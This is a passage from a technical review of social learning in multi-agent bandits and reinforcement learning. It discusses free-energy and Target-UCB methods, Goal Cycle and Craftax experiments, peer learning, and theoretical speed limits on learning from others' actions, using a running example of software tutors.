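At first the learner strongly follows the agent that prefers the first arm. The compromise policy gives that arm a probability of 98%, although the learner's own evidence gives it only a 50% chance of being the best. Even the agent that prefers the second arm has a better score than the learner, because it is more decisive. Once the learner is fairly sure that the first arm is best, it relies most on its own policy, and the score of the agent that prefers the second arm becomes much worse.

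An agent can get a good score without sharing the learner's goals, as long as it favours an arm that the learner's own rewards support. A smaller c gives others' behaviour more influence, and Mirzaei and colleagues suggest reducing c when the learner knows a relevant expert is present. With a very large c, the learner would behave almost as if it were alone.

### How the method did in different company

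Mirzaei and colleagues tested the method on the ten arms described earlier, mostly with 2,000 trials and 500 runs. They compared it with plain UCB, Thompson sampling, OUCB and Target-UCB, which gives a larger exploration bonus to arms that others pull often.

| Agents the learner watched | Free-energy method | Target-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| One that always chose the best arm | Did well, but usually lost to Target-UCB until retuned | Usually the best |
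| One that always chose the second-best arm | Switched to relying on itself | Did poorly |
| One that chose at random | Switched to relying on itself | Did poorly |
| One that always chose the worst arm | Switched to relying on itself | Did poorly |
| One that was still learning | Beat Thompson sampling alone | Improved on UCB only if the other agent was better than UCB |
| Three that chose the worst arm, two random ones and one useful one | Found the useful one | Did poorly |

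Target-UCB outperforms the free-energy learner when an expert is present because it treats other agents' choices as worth trying from the start. According to Mirzaei and colleagues, the free-energy learner can't follow an expert fully until its own results begin to indicate which agents are relevant. Its advantage is that its performance suffers little when no other agent is relevant.

The result with agents that were still learning is the most useful for the tutors, because a new kind of task has no experts. The free-energy learner beat a lone Thompson learner even when watching an agent that used UCB or ε-greedy, which are weaker methods on these arms. A weaker method still finds the best arm first in some runs, and the social learner can benefit when that happens.

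Other tests checked whether the learner could change which agent it followed. In one, an observed agent started out always right and became steadily more random, reaching pure chance at trial 1,000, while a second agent did the opposite. The learner switched from the first agent to the second. In another test, the learner could watch three agents: an expert, one that always chose the second-best arm, and an ε-greedy learner. Early on, it often followed the agent that chose the second-best arm, but it stopped once it had identified the best arm.

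The most realistic test of differing goals used three ε-greedy learners. Each could use only three arms, no two shared an arm, and only one had access to the social learner's best arm. OUCB and Target-UCB, which treat everything that others do as a hint about the same task, didn't benefit. The free-energy learner gained considerably in the first 200 trials. It also followed the relevant learner more often than it had followed an ε-greedy learner with ten arms, since an agent with only three arms learns faster.

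The gains aren't always clear in a short run. In a test with two arms, when the arms were close in value, the methods differed most after 10,000 trials and much less after 200. With few options there is little early exploration to avoid, as Karimian and colleagues found with ten arms instead of 100.

The free-energy method also performed well in tests where the action it observed was sometimes replaced by a random one. For a tutor, this might mean that a neighbour's records sometimes list the wrong lesson. Such errors make an agent that strongly prefers one arm look less decisive, but they don't systematically favour any other arm.

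### Convergence and regret

Mirzaei and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited data ends up following either itself or an agent whose policy is optimal for the learner. This result is weaker than their statement that the method keeps regret logarithmic.

When the learner is certain which arm is best, p is 1 for that arm and 0 for the others, so an agent's score is −log q(best), where q(best) is how often the agent chooses that arm. An agent that chooses it half the time scores 0.69. The learner itself scores 0, and only an agent that always chooses the best arm can match it.

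To get there, the learner must keep trying every arm, and the proof adds a small constant to every arm's probability to ensure this. If the constant never shrinks, regret can't be logarithmic. With a constant of 0.001, a learner that has already identified the best of the ten arms still pulls each of the others about once in a thousand trials. These pulls add about 10 to its regret over 2,000 trials and 20 over 4,000, so regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

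A much smaller constant would make this loss negligible in practice, and regret may well look logarithmic in the experiments. But 2,000 trials can't establish how regret grows in the long run. A proof would need to let the constant shrink slowly enough for the learner to keep exploring, or show that Thompson sampling explores enough without the constant.

### Why a new learner follows decisive strangers

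For the first few trials, the method's formula implies the opposite of what Mirzaei and colleagues describe. They write that a more uncertain learner relies less on others, and that it initially prefers policies closer to random because decisive agents may have different tasks.

A learner with no data considers all K arms equally likely to be the best, so its own score is log K. A stranger that always pulls the same arm scores c log K, whichever arm it pulls. With ten arms and c = 0.5, these scores are 2.30 and 1.15, and the learner prefers the stranger because its score is lower. If the learner watches several such agents, the most decisive gets the best score, even if its arm is the worst of the ten.

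If the stranger's favourite arm is very bad, the learner corrects its mistake quickly. Suppose the learner has not tried any arms yet, and its estimate of the stranger's policy has become as decisive as the published settings allow. If the stranger's favourite arm then gives no reward twice in a row, the learner's estimate of the probability that this arm is the best drops from 10% to 0.5%. The learner's own score is now lower than the stranger's (2.20 versus 2.81), so it goes back to relying on itself.

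The danger is greater when the stranger prefers a fairly good arm. Suppose the stranger always pulls the 0.7 arm, and the learner has pulled it often enough to be sure of its value but knows nothing about the other nine. The learner's own Thompson policy would now try one of those nine 96% of the time, because at least one of them is very likely to be better than the 0.7 arm. But the stranger's score of 1.75 is lower than the learner's 2.26, so the learner keeps following the stranger. The compromise policy tries another arm on only 0.7% of trials.

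In a real run, the learner would usually have more information than this by that point. It starts by assuming that each agent is equally likely to choose any lesson, and it revises this estimate gradually. After seeing a neighbour choose the same lesson ten evenings in a row, it estimates only a 22% chance that the neighbour will choose that lesson, rising to 63% after 30 evenings. Meanwhile, it tries several lessons itself. If it estimates from these trials that the 0.9 lesson has at least about a one in three chance of being the best, it stops following the neighbour. If it gets wrong answers from that lesson early on, it may stay with the 0.7 lesson much longer.

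This agrees with what Mirzaei and colleagues report about second-best agents, which the learner follows for a while before it trusts its own experience. They acknowledge that the method needs improvement for groups in which the best actions for the other agents are not the best for the learner. They suggest, among other changes, choosing among agents with probabilities that depend on their scores, instead of always following the one with the lowest score. That would give the learner's own policy a regular chance to explore.

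### How fair and how broad the tests were

The comparisons favoured the free-energy method because Mirzaei and colleagues searched for the best values of its main settings, but gave OUCB and Target-UCB the values recommended in their original papers. They also retuned their own method for groups with an expert, and it then matched Target-UCB. Tuning might have improved Target-UCB too, although its guarantee limits how far anyone can reduce its exploration.

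The free-energy method also builds on Thompson sampling, while the two methods it was compared with build on UCB. Thompson sampling already did better than UCB on these arms without social learning, so a large lead over Target-UCB may come partly from the better starting point. The fairest comparison is with Thompson sampling alone, which the free-energy method outperformed when it observed other learners and trailed only slightly when it observed useless agents.

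Most of the agents with other goals were also artificial. A learner can easily reject an agent that always chooses the worst arm, because it soon finds out from its own rewards that the arm is bad. The tutors' neighbours are more likely to resemble the participants in Witt and colleagues' study, whose rewards were related but not identical. If most pupils' favourite lesson is the second or third best for the tutor's own pupil, the tutor faces the case the free-energy method handles least well.

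The method also ignores some useful information, because the learner can only follow an agent or disregard it. A tutor could learn what to avoid from a neighbour that reliably chooses lessons that fail for the tutor's own pupil. Mirzaei and colleagues list learning from such neighbours as possible future work, along with handling tasks that change over time. A tutor would need both, since what helps a pupil may change over the school year.

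Finally, the published tests cover only bandits. Lessons in a real course build on one another, so a neighbour's choice may depend on what its pupil already knows, and the tutor would have to compare the pupils' situations as well as their preferences. Each test also had only one social learner, while the other agents learned alone or followed fixed rules, so no two agents ever followed each other.

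## Whether agents trained by reward come to learn from others

All the social bandit methods described so far include a hand-written rule for using other agents' choices, such as CountGreedy's rule of copying the most-pulled arm. Such rules are harder to write for tasks with many steps. A delivery robot sees other robots moving in its camera image, but it gets no list of their actions, and a turn that is right at one corner may be wrong at the next. Some researchers have therefore left the rule out. They put an agent among others, reward it only for its own task, and test whether it starts to use what it sees them do.

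### Other agents as part of the scene

An early method still had a built-in rule. In implicit imitation, which Price and Boutilier (2003) describe in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, the learner sees how another agent, the mentor, moves from one situation to the next, but not its actions or rewards. The learner estimates the value of each situation s, meaning the reward it can expect from there on, as

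V(s) = R(s) + γ × max(A(s), M(s)).

Here R(s) is the learner's own reward in that situation, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A(s) is the average value of the next situation if the learner takes its best known action, and M(s) is the same average if it moves as the mentor does. The learner can calculate M(s) before it knows which action produces the mentor's move, and it uses M(s) only where its data on the mentor are reliable enough. In a maze with a 133-step solution, a learner with a mentor could find the goal reliably after about 20,000 steps, while a learner on its own needed about 200,000. A mentor with a different goal could also help. In another maze, the mentor's route included a shortcut that the learner had missed, and the learner reached its own goal almost twice as often by using it.

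In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) trained a standard actor-critic agent to find a goal in one of the eight corners of a two-room map. A scripted teacher knew which corner held the goal and went straight there. The learner saw the teacher as a mark on the map and received a reward only when it reached the goal itself.

The teacher helped only when the map didn't show the goal. In that case, learners with and without a teacher did equally well at first, but later the ones with a teacher reached the goal in fewer steps. An agent that checks eight equally likely corners in a fixed order visits 4.5 of them on average to find the goal, while a follower visits only one. On the largest training map, lone learners that couldn't see the goal sometimes failed to find it. A learner that had followed the teacher on smaller maps succeeded there almost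 immediately.

In a harder version, the learner saw only its immediate surroundings, so it could lose sight of the teacher. It learned to find the teacher, stay close and follow it to the goal, and it could also do this on a new map of nine rooms without further training. But it had learned little about the rooms, and without the teacher, it waited in the first room for the teacher to appear. Borsa and colleagues solved this by hiding the teacher more and more often during training, until the learner could reach the goal alone.

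The teacher was worth following because it knew where the goal was. A tutor's neighbours have no such knowledge about its pupil, but they may teach better. The tutor would then have to learn a skill from them, which is harder than following another agent to a place.

### Why a demonstration can leave a novice unchanged

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) studies experts that are better at the task but have no special knowledge of the current episode. It first explains why ordinary training makes it hard for agents to learn from such experts.

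Suppose an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and gets a reward only at the goal. A novice that moves at random will almost never open the door, so it should gain a lot from seeing an expert do it. Policy-gradient training, a standard method, changes the parameters of the novice's network in the direction

Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) × R_t,

where the sum runs over all the steps t of an episode. The probability that the novice gave to its own action a_t in situation s_t is π(a_t | s_t), and ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in parameters that would make that action more likely. R_t is the discounted reward that the novice collects after that step.

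If the novice sees the expert open the door but doesn't reach the goal itself in that episode, R_t is zero at every step. Every term in the sum is then zero, so training on that episode doesn't change the network.

Methods that estimate the value of actions have a similar problem. In Q-learning, the network learns to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. While the agent receives no reward, all these predictions shrink towards zero. The network can then predict accurately by outputting zero for every situation, so it doesn't need to distinguish an open door from a closed one.

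Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict the agent's next view from its current view and action. The training signal is the average absolute difference between the predicted image and the real one. If the network predicts that a door will stay closed and an expert opens it, training on the error adjusts the layers that the prediction shares with the policy. To predict the view accurately, the network has to anticipate what other agents will do, even though no labels show which shapes in the image are agents. The prediction task gives no reward for copying other agents, so the novice can still ignore an expert that isn't useful.

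### Learning to follow experts in Goal Cycle

Goal Cycle tests whether agents trained by reward come to learn from others. It is a 13 by 13 grid with three goals that look identical. An agent gets 1 point for the first goal it reaches and 1 for each further goal it reaches in the right order, and loses 1.5 for a goal in the wrong order. The goals' positions and the right order change each episode.

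Three goals have only two possible cyclic orders, so an agent that picks its second goal at random is right half the time and loses 0.25 points on average. A skilled agent takes this risk because the guess reveals the order whether it is right or wrong, and the agent then earns a point for every later goal. An agent that hasn't yet learned to remember the result of its guess loses points on average by continuing, so its best policy is to stop after the first goal.

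Ndousse and colleagues also added a prestige cue, a visible sign of success. Each agent turned from red to blue as it collected points and lost the blue after a penalty. Novices could therefore see roughly how well an agent had recently done, as well as its actions. The tutors in the running example have no such cue.

The main comparison used five training runs for each type of agent. Agents that trained alone, with or without the prediction task, all stopped after one goal and never scored more than 1. The same was true of agents that trained beside experts without an added task. With both experts and the prediction task, most runs ended with a higher score than the experts', but some failed completely. A simpler added task, reproducing the current view, also helped. Ndousse and colleagues write that predicting the next view worked better, but they report in a figure caption that four of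 the five runs with the simpler task outscored the experts.

The successful novices beat the experts by free riding. They waited while an expert tried the goals and took any penalty, then followed once the order was clear. An agent that only imitated the expert would have copied the risky guess.

The zero-gradient argument doesn't fully explain these results, because the first goal in Goal Cycle always brings a reward. The penalties keep a lone novice from discovering the rest of the task. But an agent can learn the task alone if the penalty starts low and gradually rises, which is how the experts were trained. Novices that watched experts learned it with the full penalty in place from the start.

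The penalty also gave the novices a reason to watch the experts. When Ndousse and colleagues removed it, the novices learned to find the order themselves and didn't come to rely on the experts. The quality of the experts also mattered. Novices trained with imperfect experts still did better than agents trained alone, but they surpassed the experts in only one run in five.

### What the followers could do elsewhere

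Ndousse and colleagues then put the trained agents into three new environments with new experts and no further training. One was Goal Cycle with four goals, which has six possible orders instead of two. The others were a set of four rooms and a maze, each with a single goal behind walls. Agents that had learned to follow experts did better in all three than agents trained alone or by behavioural cloning. The clones also did worse in all three than the three-goal experts they had copied. With four goals, even those experts repeatedly went to the wrong goal and ended with large negative scores.

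The followers could still outperform the other agents in the maze when two randomly moving agents joined the experts. This test is easier than it may seem, because random movement is easy to distinguish from movement toward a goal.

Following experts can replace a skill that an agent already has. In one run, the novice first learned to solve the three-goal task both with experts and alone. After about 500,000 episodes, it came to depend on the experts and stopped exploring when they were absent. Ndousse and colleagues resumed training from that point, with solo episodes three-quarters of the time. The agent then kept both abilities and did better alone than agents trained only alone.

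A tutor with an occasional view of its neighbours would need the same mixture, but it couldn't acquire these abilities during a school year of 200 evenings, because a full training run in Goal Cycle took 1.5 million episodes and 375 million steps. Its developers would have to train it to learn from others in advance, using a large number of simulated pupils and neighbours. Whether that ability works with real pupils depends on how closely the simulation resembles them.

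### Remembering after the expert has left

The followers in Goal Cycle needed an expert in view. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents that could watch an expert once and continue after it had left. The Google DeepMind group built a three-dimensional version of the game with uneven ground and obstacles. An agent gains 1 point for each goal it reaches in the right order, in either direction around the cycle, and loses 1 for a wrong goal. With five goals, a random order has a one in twelve chance of being right.

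Their method adds five things to ordinary reinforcement learning:

- Memory: a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next.
- An expert: a scripted agent that knows the right order.
- Dropout: the expert disappears and reappears at random during training episodes.
- An attention task: the network has to predict where the expert is relative to the agent. It needs the true position as a training target, but not afterwards.
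- Adaptive difficulty: the training worlds become larger, rougher and more varied as the agent gets better at learning from the expert.

Bhoopchand and colleagues removed components of the agent and its training one at a time. Agents scored nothing when memory, the expert or the attention task was removed. Those that trained without an expert learned to avoid the goals. Without expert dropout, agents could follow the expert but didn't learn to remember what it had shown them. Adaptive difficulty was unnecessary in small, empty worlds but crucial in complex ones.

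To measure what an agent gets from an expert, the group defined a cultural transmission score:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E.

E is the expert's score in an episode. A_full is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, A_half is its score with the expert present only for the first half, and A_solo is its score with the expert absent. The following table shows the calculation for an expert that scores 20.

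| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't solve the task, with or without the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows but doesn't remember | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves the task without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A CT of zero can therefore mean that the agent learned nothing from the expert or that it had nothing left to learn. One agent, trained in a small world with four goals, passed through all four rows. Its CT rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow, approached 1 as it learned to remember, and then fell back towards zero while its points kept rising. By then it could find the right order by trying goals itself, and it moved around the cycle more efficiently than the expert. An agent trained without an expert never reached this stage. The first agent did because following the expert had given it enough experience of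 success to learn how to explore.

In the main test of memory, the expert was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 8,100. Agents trained with dropout continued to score well for several stretches of 900 steps after the expert left, although no training episode had lasted more than 1,800 steps. Agents trained without dropout failed as soon as the expert left. The agents could also learn from recordings of a human player, but all the recordings came from one member of the research team.

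Another test relied on both directions around the cycle giving the same reward. In 1,000 trials, the expert showed the agent one direction or the other, and every complete cycle the agent made went in the direction it had seen. This shows that the agent was copying the expert, because if it had only learned from the expert how to search, it would sometimes have gone the other way.

The agent also copied bad demonstrations. When the expert visited the goals in the wrong order, the agent repeated that order even after the expert had left, although it lost a point for each wrong goal. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had never had a reason to check a demonstration against its own rewards. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of experts, including unreliable ones and ones with different aims, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone.

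The experts in these experiments were scripts, which someone has to write for each new task. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) avoids this by having the next generation of agents learn from trained agents.

### Experts with other preferences

In Goal Cycle, the expert and the novice were rewarded for the same things. Drivers on a motorway, however, differ in their destinations, preferred speeds and following distances. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for learning from agents whose goals may differ from the learner's. Like implicit imitation, the method has social learning built in. It receives the other agents' situations and actions directly, labelled by agent, but not their rewards or goals.

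The method assumes that all agents' rewards depend on the same features of the world but weight them differently, as in Jung and colleagues' examples. The learner estimates each observed agent's weights and its successor features, which are the discounted future totals of each feature that the agent's behaviour will produce. Multiplying another agent's successor features by the learner's own weights gives the value that behaviour would have for the learner.

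Suppose the features are speed and closeness to other cars, and the learner's weights are 1 and −2. From its current position, driving like driver A would give totals of 8 for speed and 3 for closeness, and driving like driver B would give 5 and 1. A's behaviour is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to the learner and B's is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so for now the learner does what B would do. Driver A may still be driving very well by its own weights if they don't penalise closeness.

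To get these estimates, the learner alternates between two steps:

1. It looks for successor features and weights that explain each agent's choices, on the assumption that agents are more likely to choose actions that are worth more to them.
2. It looks for features of single steps that fit these totals. The features of one step should equal the total from that step on, minus γ times the total from the next step on.

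Another agent's actions alone can't show whether the learner would benefit from what that agent prefers, as in Jung and colleagues' two-world example. Filos and colleagues' learner resolves this with its own rewards, because the features it uses to explain other agents' actions must also explain those rewards. It therefore still has to explore for itself.

The experiments used a driving simulator and covered three conditions, with three runs each. When the other cars had the same goal as the learner, pure imitation learned fastest, but the new method was competitive and clearly better than learning alone. When the other cars stood still and so showed nothing useful, imitation did badly, while the new method did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. When the other drivers had a mixture of preferences, the new method beat every alternative.

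It also adapted quickly to new goals. In a grid with coins of different colours, Filos and colleagues changed which colours the learner should collect or avoid. The learner already had estimates of the features, so it only needed to find the new weights. It reached the maximum reward after one episode, while an imitation method that also used rewards from the environment needed 100.

A tutor could use the same idea if all pupils' responses to lessons depended on a few features of the lessons, such as difficulty or amount of reading. If it knew how much each feature mattered for its own pupil, it could then work out which neighbour's approach would help most at each point in a course. The method would be less useful if the pupil's response also depended on something specific to that pupil that no other tutor's choices reflected.

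### A test that left little to gain

These successes come mostly from small navigation tasks. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) tried a more varied task by adapting Craftax-Classic, a simplified two-dimensional relative of the video game Minecraft, for several players. (Jaques had also worked on Goal Cycle and the driving experiments.) Agents gather materials, make tools, find food and fight monsters. They earn a point the first time they complete each of 22 achievements, and they gain or lose a little when their health changes.

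Ye and colleagues trained new agents alongside experts already trained in the game. In some conditions, the new agents also had to predict other players' positions and possessions, a variant of the added task from Goal Cycle. In the solo condition, the experts were present but invisible to the new agent, which could still use the tools they left behind.

| What the new agent saw | Average achievements |
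|---|---|
| No experts | 15.44 |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 |
| Experts throughout, with the added task | 15.44 |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 |
| Experts for the first 50 steps, with the added task | 15.12 |

The cultural transmission score was −0.056 without the added task and −0.010 with it, each with an uncertainty of about 0.08. Ye and colleagues conclude that the agents had little ability to learn from others and that the field needs better methods.

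However, the experts averaged only 15.84 achievements, 0.40 more than agents that couldn't see them. A new agent that matched the experts perfectly, both while they were in view and after they disappeared, would have had a CT of 0.40 / 15.84, or about 0.025. That is less than a third of the uncertainty, so this test could not have distinguished perfect learning from none. Only an agent that scored well above its experts could have had a clearly positive CT.

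A stronger expert would have made the test more informative. Ye and colleagues mention an earlier agent that completed about 90% of the achievements, or nearly 20, after a billion training steps, ten times the number in their own experiments. A perfect learner would have had a CT of about 0.22 alongside an expert that good.

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested a single trained agent with and without an expert, to see what it picked up within an episode. But Ye and colleagues trained a separate agent for each condition, so their score also reflects whether seeing experts sped up training. An agent that saw experts might well have learned from them and still scored no higher than one that had learned the same things alone.

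Craftax-Classic itself may also hinder learning from others. Agents spread out to find materials, so they rarely see each other. When Ye and colleagues rewarded agents for staying close together, the agents did so but completed fewer achievements, probably because they explored less and collected fewer materials. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, a novice could avoid penalties by waiting near an expert. Craftax-Classic has no comparable penalty for trying things out, and an agent can complete many of the early achievements without help.

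The agents did help each other without watching one another. In groups of four that all learned from scratch, more than 90% of the times an agent used a crafting table, another agent had placed it. If they had picked tables at random, the figure would have been about 75%. An agent that finds a table can skip collecting the wood for one. Software tutors could benefit in the same way if one left a good set of exercises for the others to use, even without observing each other's lessons.

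### Tests with more room for improvement

The full version of Craftax is much harder than the classic one, so agents have more to learn. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) adapts the full version for a few agents that have to work together, so it is better suited to studying teamwork than agents that pursue their own rewards.

In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, the expert was clearly better than agents that learned alone, so other agents could gain by watching it. All the social learners collected more reward than the best lone learner while the expert was present, and those that used the expert's behaviour to estimate the value of actions matched the expert. But these agents also had their rules for social learning built in, so the experiment shows that such rules can help, not whether training by reward would produce them.

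Jha and colleagues propose a stricter test for populations of language-model agents. They compare agents that can observe others with agents that cannot, giving both the same total resources for planning, learning, choosing whom to observe and carrying out tasks. To pass, a population must achieve more than the same agents would alone with the same resources, and merely dividing up a search and sharing the results with little effort isn't enough. The observed agents are still learning too, so the value of watching any one of them changes over time.

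## What happens when every learner watches the others

In most of the experiments so far, only one agent watched the others. If every school installs the same kind of social tutor, the tutors will watch each other. A lesson might then be popular because it works, or only because the tutors copied each other.

### Twenty learners on a network

Lupu and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents that all used Target-UCB, which gives an arm a larger exploration bonus if others have pulled it more often than the learner has. They linked the agents in a chain, a loop, a clique (where every agent sees every other), a random network or a small-world network, which combines local clusters with a few long-range links. Each agent compared its own pulls with its neighbours' average. Over 1,000 trials with ten randomly generated arms, the groups on all five networks had much lower regret than a single agent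 using plain UCB.

The agents begin by pulling every arm once, so all the counts are equal and nobody has an exploration bonus. Each agent then goes back to an arm that paid on its own first pull, and the counts diverge because the agents had different luck. On the tutors' ten arms, about two of the 20 agents would get nothing from their first pull of the 0.9 arm. Some of the other 18 keep pulling it, their counts rise, and the unlucky two get a bonus for trying it again. Bad luck on the first pull can hide the best arm from the whole clique only if all 20 agents get nothing from it.

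The proven limit on Target-UCB's regret doesn't cover these groups. It assumes that the observed agents pull the best arm often enough, and here the observed agents are the learners themselves.

The lone UCB agent was also easy to beat. With UCB's standard bonus of √(2 ln t / N), it would by a rough calculation have a regret of about 140 over 1,000 trials on the tutors' ten arms, while Lai and Robbins' formula gives only about 43. Target-UCB's bonus is never larger than UCB's, so the groups may have gained partly by exploring less, which a lone agent could also do. A lone Thompson sampler would have been a better comparison.

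Lupu and colleagues also didn't compare their groups with agents that see each other's rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much the groups lost by seeing only actions.

### Asking peers for advice

In tasks with many steps, a neighbour's latest action may not fit the learner's situation. In *Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023), each agent instead asked its peers what they would do in its situation. Four agents started from scratch, each in its own copy of the same task. At every step of training, an agent collected a suggested action from each peer and from its own policy, and carried out one of them. After training, each agent had to perform alone.

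An agent picked a peer's suggestion with a probability proportional to e^(v/τ), where v was its trust in that peer. τ shrank during training, so the agent increasingly favoured the peers it trusted most. Trust combined the agent's own estimate of how good the suggested action was, its record of what happened after it took that peer's advice, and a similar record for the whole group. Through the group record, the agents shared outcomes as well as actions.

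In four of the tasks, a simulated robot had to learn to move. In the other two, which used grids of different sizes, the agent had to reach a goal at the edge. The table gives average reward over all of training, so it reflects learning speed as well as final skill.

| Task | Alone | Peers using trust | Peers picking advice at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,270 | 9,014 | 9,129 |
| Walker2d | 1,558 | 2,160 | 1,970 |
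| Ant | 2,694 | 2,459 | 2,109 |
| Hopper | 2,059 | 2,123 | 2,483 |
| Room, 21 × 21 | 46 | 72 | 68 |
| Room, 27 × 27 | 32 | 58 | 69 |

Derstroff and colleagues write that peer learning did better than learning alone in three of the four robot tasks, but by these averages it did better in only two, Walker2d and Hopper. The lead in Hopper was tiny compared with the variation between runs. The gains in the two rooms were much clearer.

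Picking advice at random worked better than using trust in three of the six tasks, so most of the benefit can't come from knowing which agents to trust. It more likely comes from variety, because four agents that started with different random networks suggest different actions, and each agent gets to try some it wouldn't have come up with itself.

Trust did matter when a peer was hostile. In one test, an agent always advised the others to move away from the goal. The others learned to ignore it and still did better than an agent training alone. Larger groups of up to ten agents did slightly better than pairs, but the difference wasn't significant.

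### Copying, testing and adopting

Groups can also learn with a much cruder rule. An agent looks at which option a random member of the group is choosing, then decides whether to adopt it based on its own latest experience of that option. *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups* (2017) notes that researchers have found this two-step pattern in data on people and animals.

*Collaboratively Learning the Best Option, Using Bounded Memory* (2018) applies the rule to bandits. An agent pulls a random peer's favourite arm and, if the reward is 1, adopts that arm as its own favourite. The paper proves that as the group grows, the probability that every agent ends up pulling only the best arm approaches 1, even though each agent has almost no memory.

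Suppose a share x of the tutors prefers the 0.9 lesson and the rest prefer the 0.7 lesson. In each round, a share x(1 − x) of the tutors prefers the 0.7 lesson but copies a tutor that prefers the 0.9 lesson, and 90% of them switch. An equal share copies in the other direction, and 70% of those switch. The share of tutors that prefers the better lesson therefore grows by 0.2x(1 − x) per round, rising from 10% to 90% in about 22 rounds.

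A larger group is more likely to settle on the better lesson. If the tutors act one at a time and ten out of 100 start with the better lesson, that lesson has about an 8% chance of dying out by bad luck. With 100 out of 1,000, the chance is practically zero. A larger group doesn't settle any faster, though. Once most tutors have switched, the share that still prefers the worse lesson shrinks by about a fifth per round, whether there are a hundred tutors or a million.

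### Why a large group that sees only actions learns slowly

Economists have found a similar limit on how fast agents learn, even when the agents reason much better than these. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of shop owners in different towns selling the same new product. Demand is either high everywhere or low everywhere, and the best price depends on which. Every day, each owner sees how many customers come in, sets a price, and sees all the others' prices but not their customer numbers. The owners draw correct conclusions from everything they see and always set the price that looks best that day.

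In the long run, a lone owner's chance of choosing the wrong price on day t shrinks like e^(−rt), where r depends on how informative the customer numbers are. If n owners shared their numbers, the chance would shrink like e^(−nrt), because each would learn from n times as much data. Harel and colleagues proved that when owners see each other's prices but not each other's customer numbers, the rate stays below a constant no matter how many owners there are. If the private information follows a normal distribution, that constant is 4r.

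As a rough guide, a hundred owners who shared their numbers would know after two days what a lone owner would know after 200. Owners who saw only prices would need at least 50 days to learn as much, even if there were a million of them.

The reason is that people who learn from each other's actions stop acting on their own evidence. Suppose that by bad luck most owners start with the wrong price. Each of them sees the others agreeing and becomes more confident, so each needs stronger private evidence to change. As long as nobody changes, the agreement looks like further confirmation. Harel and colleagues proved that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every owner's private evidence will almost certainly favour the right price. But none of them acts on that evidence, so the others can't find out about it.

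Learners can start following the majority almost immediately. Harel and colleagues considered larger and larger groups with the same total evidence, so that each member's evidence became weaker. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that everyone will follow the first day's majority on the second day and for any fixed number of days after that. By a short calculation, that majority is right about 79% of the time. A group that shared its evidence would be right 84% of the time on the first day and 98% on the fourth.

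### Other networks and other strategies

Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, proved that the speed limit holds on any network in which information can travel from every agent to every other, even if each agent sees only a few neighbours. It also holds for agents that care about the future, which might sometimes choose a worse action to draw information out of others.

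One argument is that agents who all watch one another cannot keep learning at a very high speed. Each agent could simply copy a neighbour, so they all end up learning at the same speed. If that speed were very high, what an agent saw others do would soon be far more reliable than its own evidence. It would then ignore its own evidence, and the others would learn nothing new from its actions. Nobody would be adding information, so the group's learning would slow down.

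When private signals are right 90% of the time, the group learns at most ten times as fast as a lone agent, so a group of 1,000 loses at least 99% of its information. The same formula gives a looser limit for weaker signals, about 40 times a lone agent's speed if they are right only 60% of the time. Harel and colleagues' formula, which covers only short-sighted agents who all see each other, gives about four times in both cases.

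*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) showed that whatever rules the agents follow, the slowest learner in the group can't learn faster than a fixed limit. Selfishness and clever reasoning therefore don't explain the limit, and a company that programmed every tutor couldn't remove it as long as each tutor saw the others' choices but not their evidence. To be right almost always, an agent has to go along with the group even against its own evidence, but it can only inform the others of that evidence by acting on it.

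A designer can still choose rules that do better than learning alone. When everyone sees everyone, an agent following Brandl's rule acts on its own evidence if that evidence strongly favours one option, and otherwise copies the most popular choice of the previous round. This gets arbitrarily close to the limit as the group grows. Letting rational agents see their neighbours' evidence also helps, but the limit then depends on the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so sharing with five neighbours in a network of thousands doesn't give an agent the whole network's information.

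### What changes in a bandit

These theorems don't apply directly to the tutors. The shop owners learn the same amount from their customers whatever price they set, while a tutor learns about a lesson only by giving it. The same price is also best for all the owners, but the best lesson may differ between pupils.

The first difference makes a wrong consensus more dangerous in a bandit. The owners keep getting new customers, so their evidence eventually becomes strong enough to break the consensus. But if all the tutors stop giving the best lesson, they get no more evidence about it. In the extreme case, if every tutor used CountGreedy and copied the lesson the whole group had given most often, the most popular lesson on the first evening would remain the most popular forever, and no tutor would learn anything.

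But the tutors also have more to gain from each other. A lone bandit learner's regret keeps growing, whereas a lone shop owner makes only a limited number of mistakes in total because it gets information without having to experiment. Even a slow flow of information from others could therefore greatly reduce the bandit learner's regret. Target-UCB and the copy-and-test rule avoid the extreme case because each agent's own rewards affect what it does next, so its choices keep carrying information.

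### When fewer connections help

More connections between learners can do harm when a problem has many dead ends that look promising. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents that copied more successful ones. On complex problems, groups in networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the end, because everyone soon adopted the best solution found so far and stopped searching for others.

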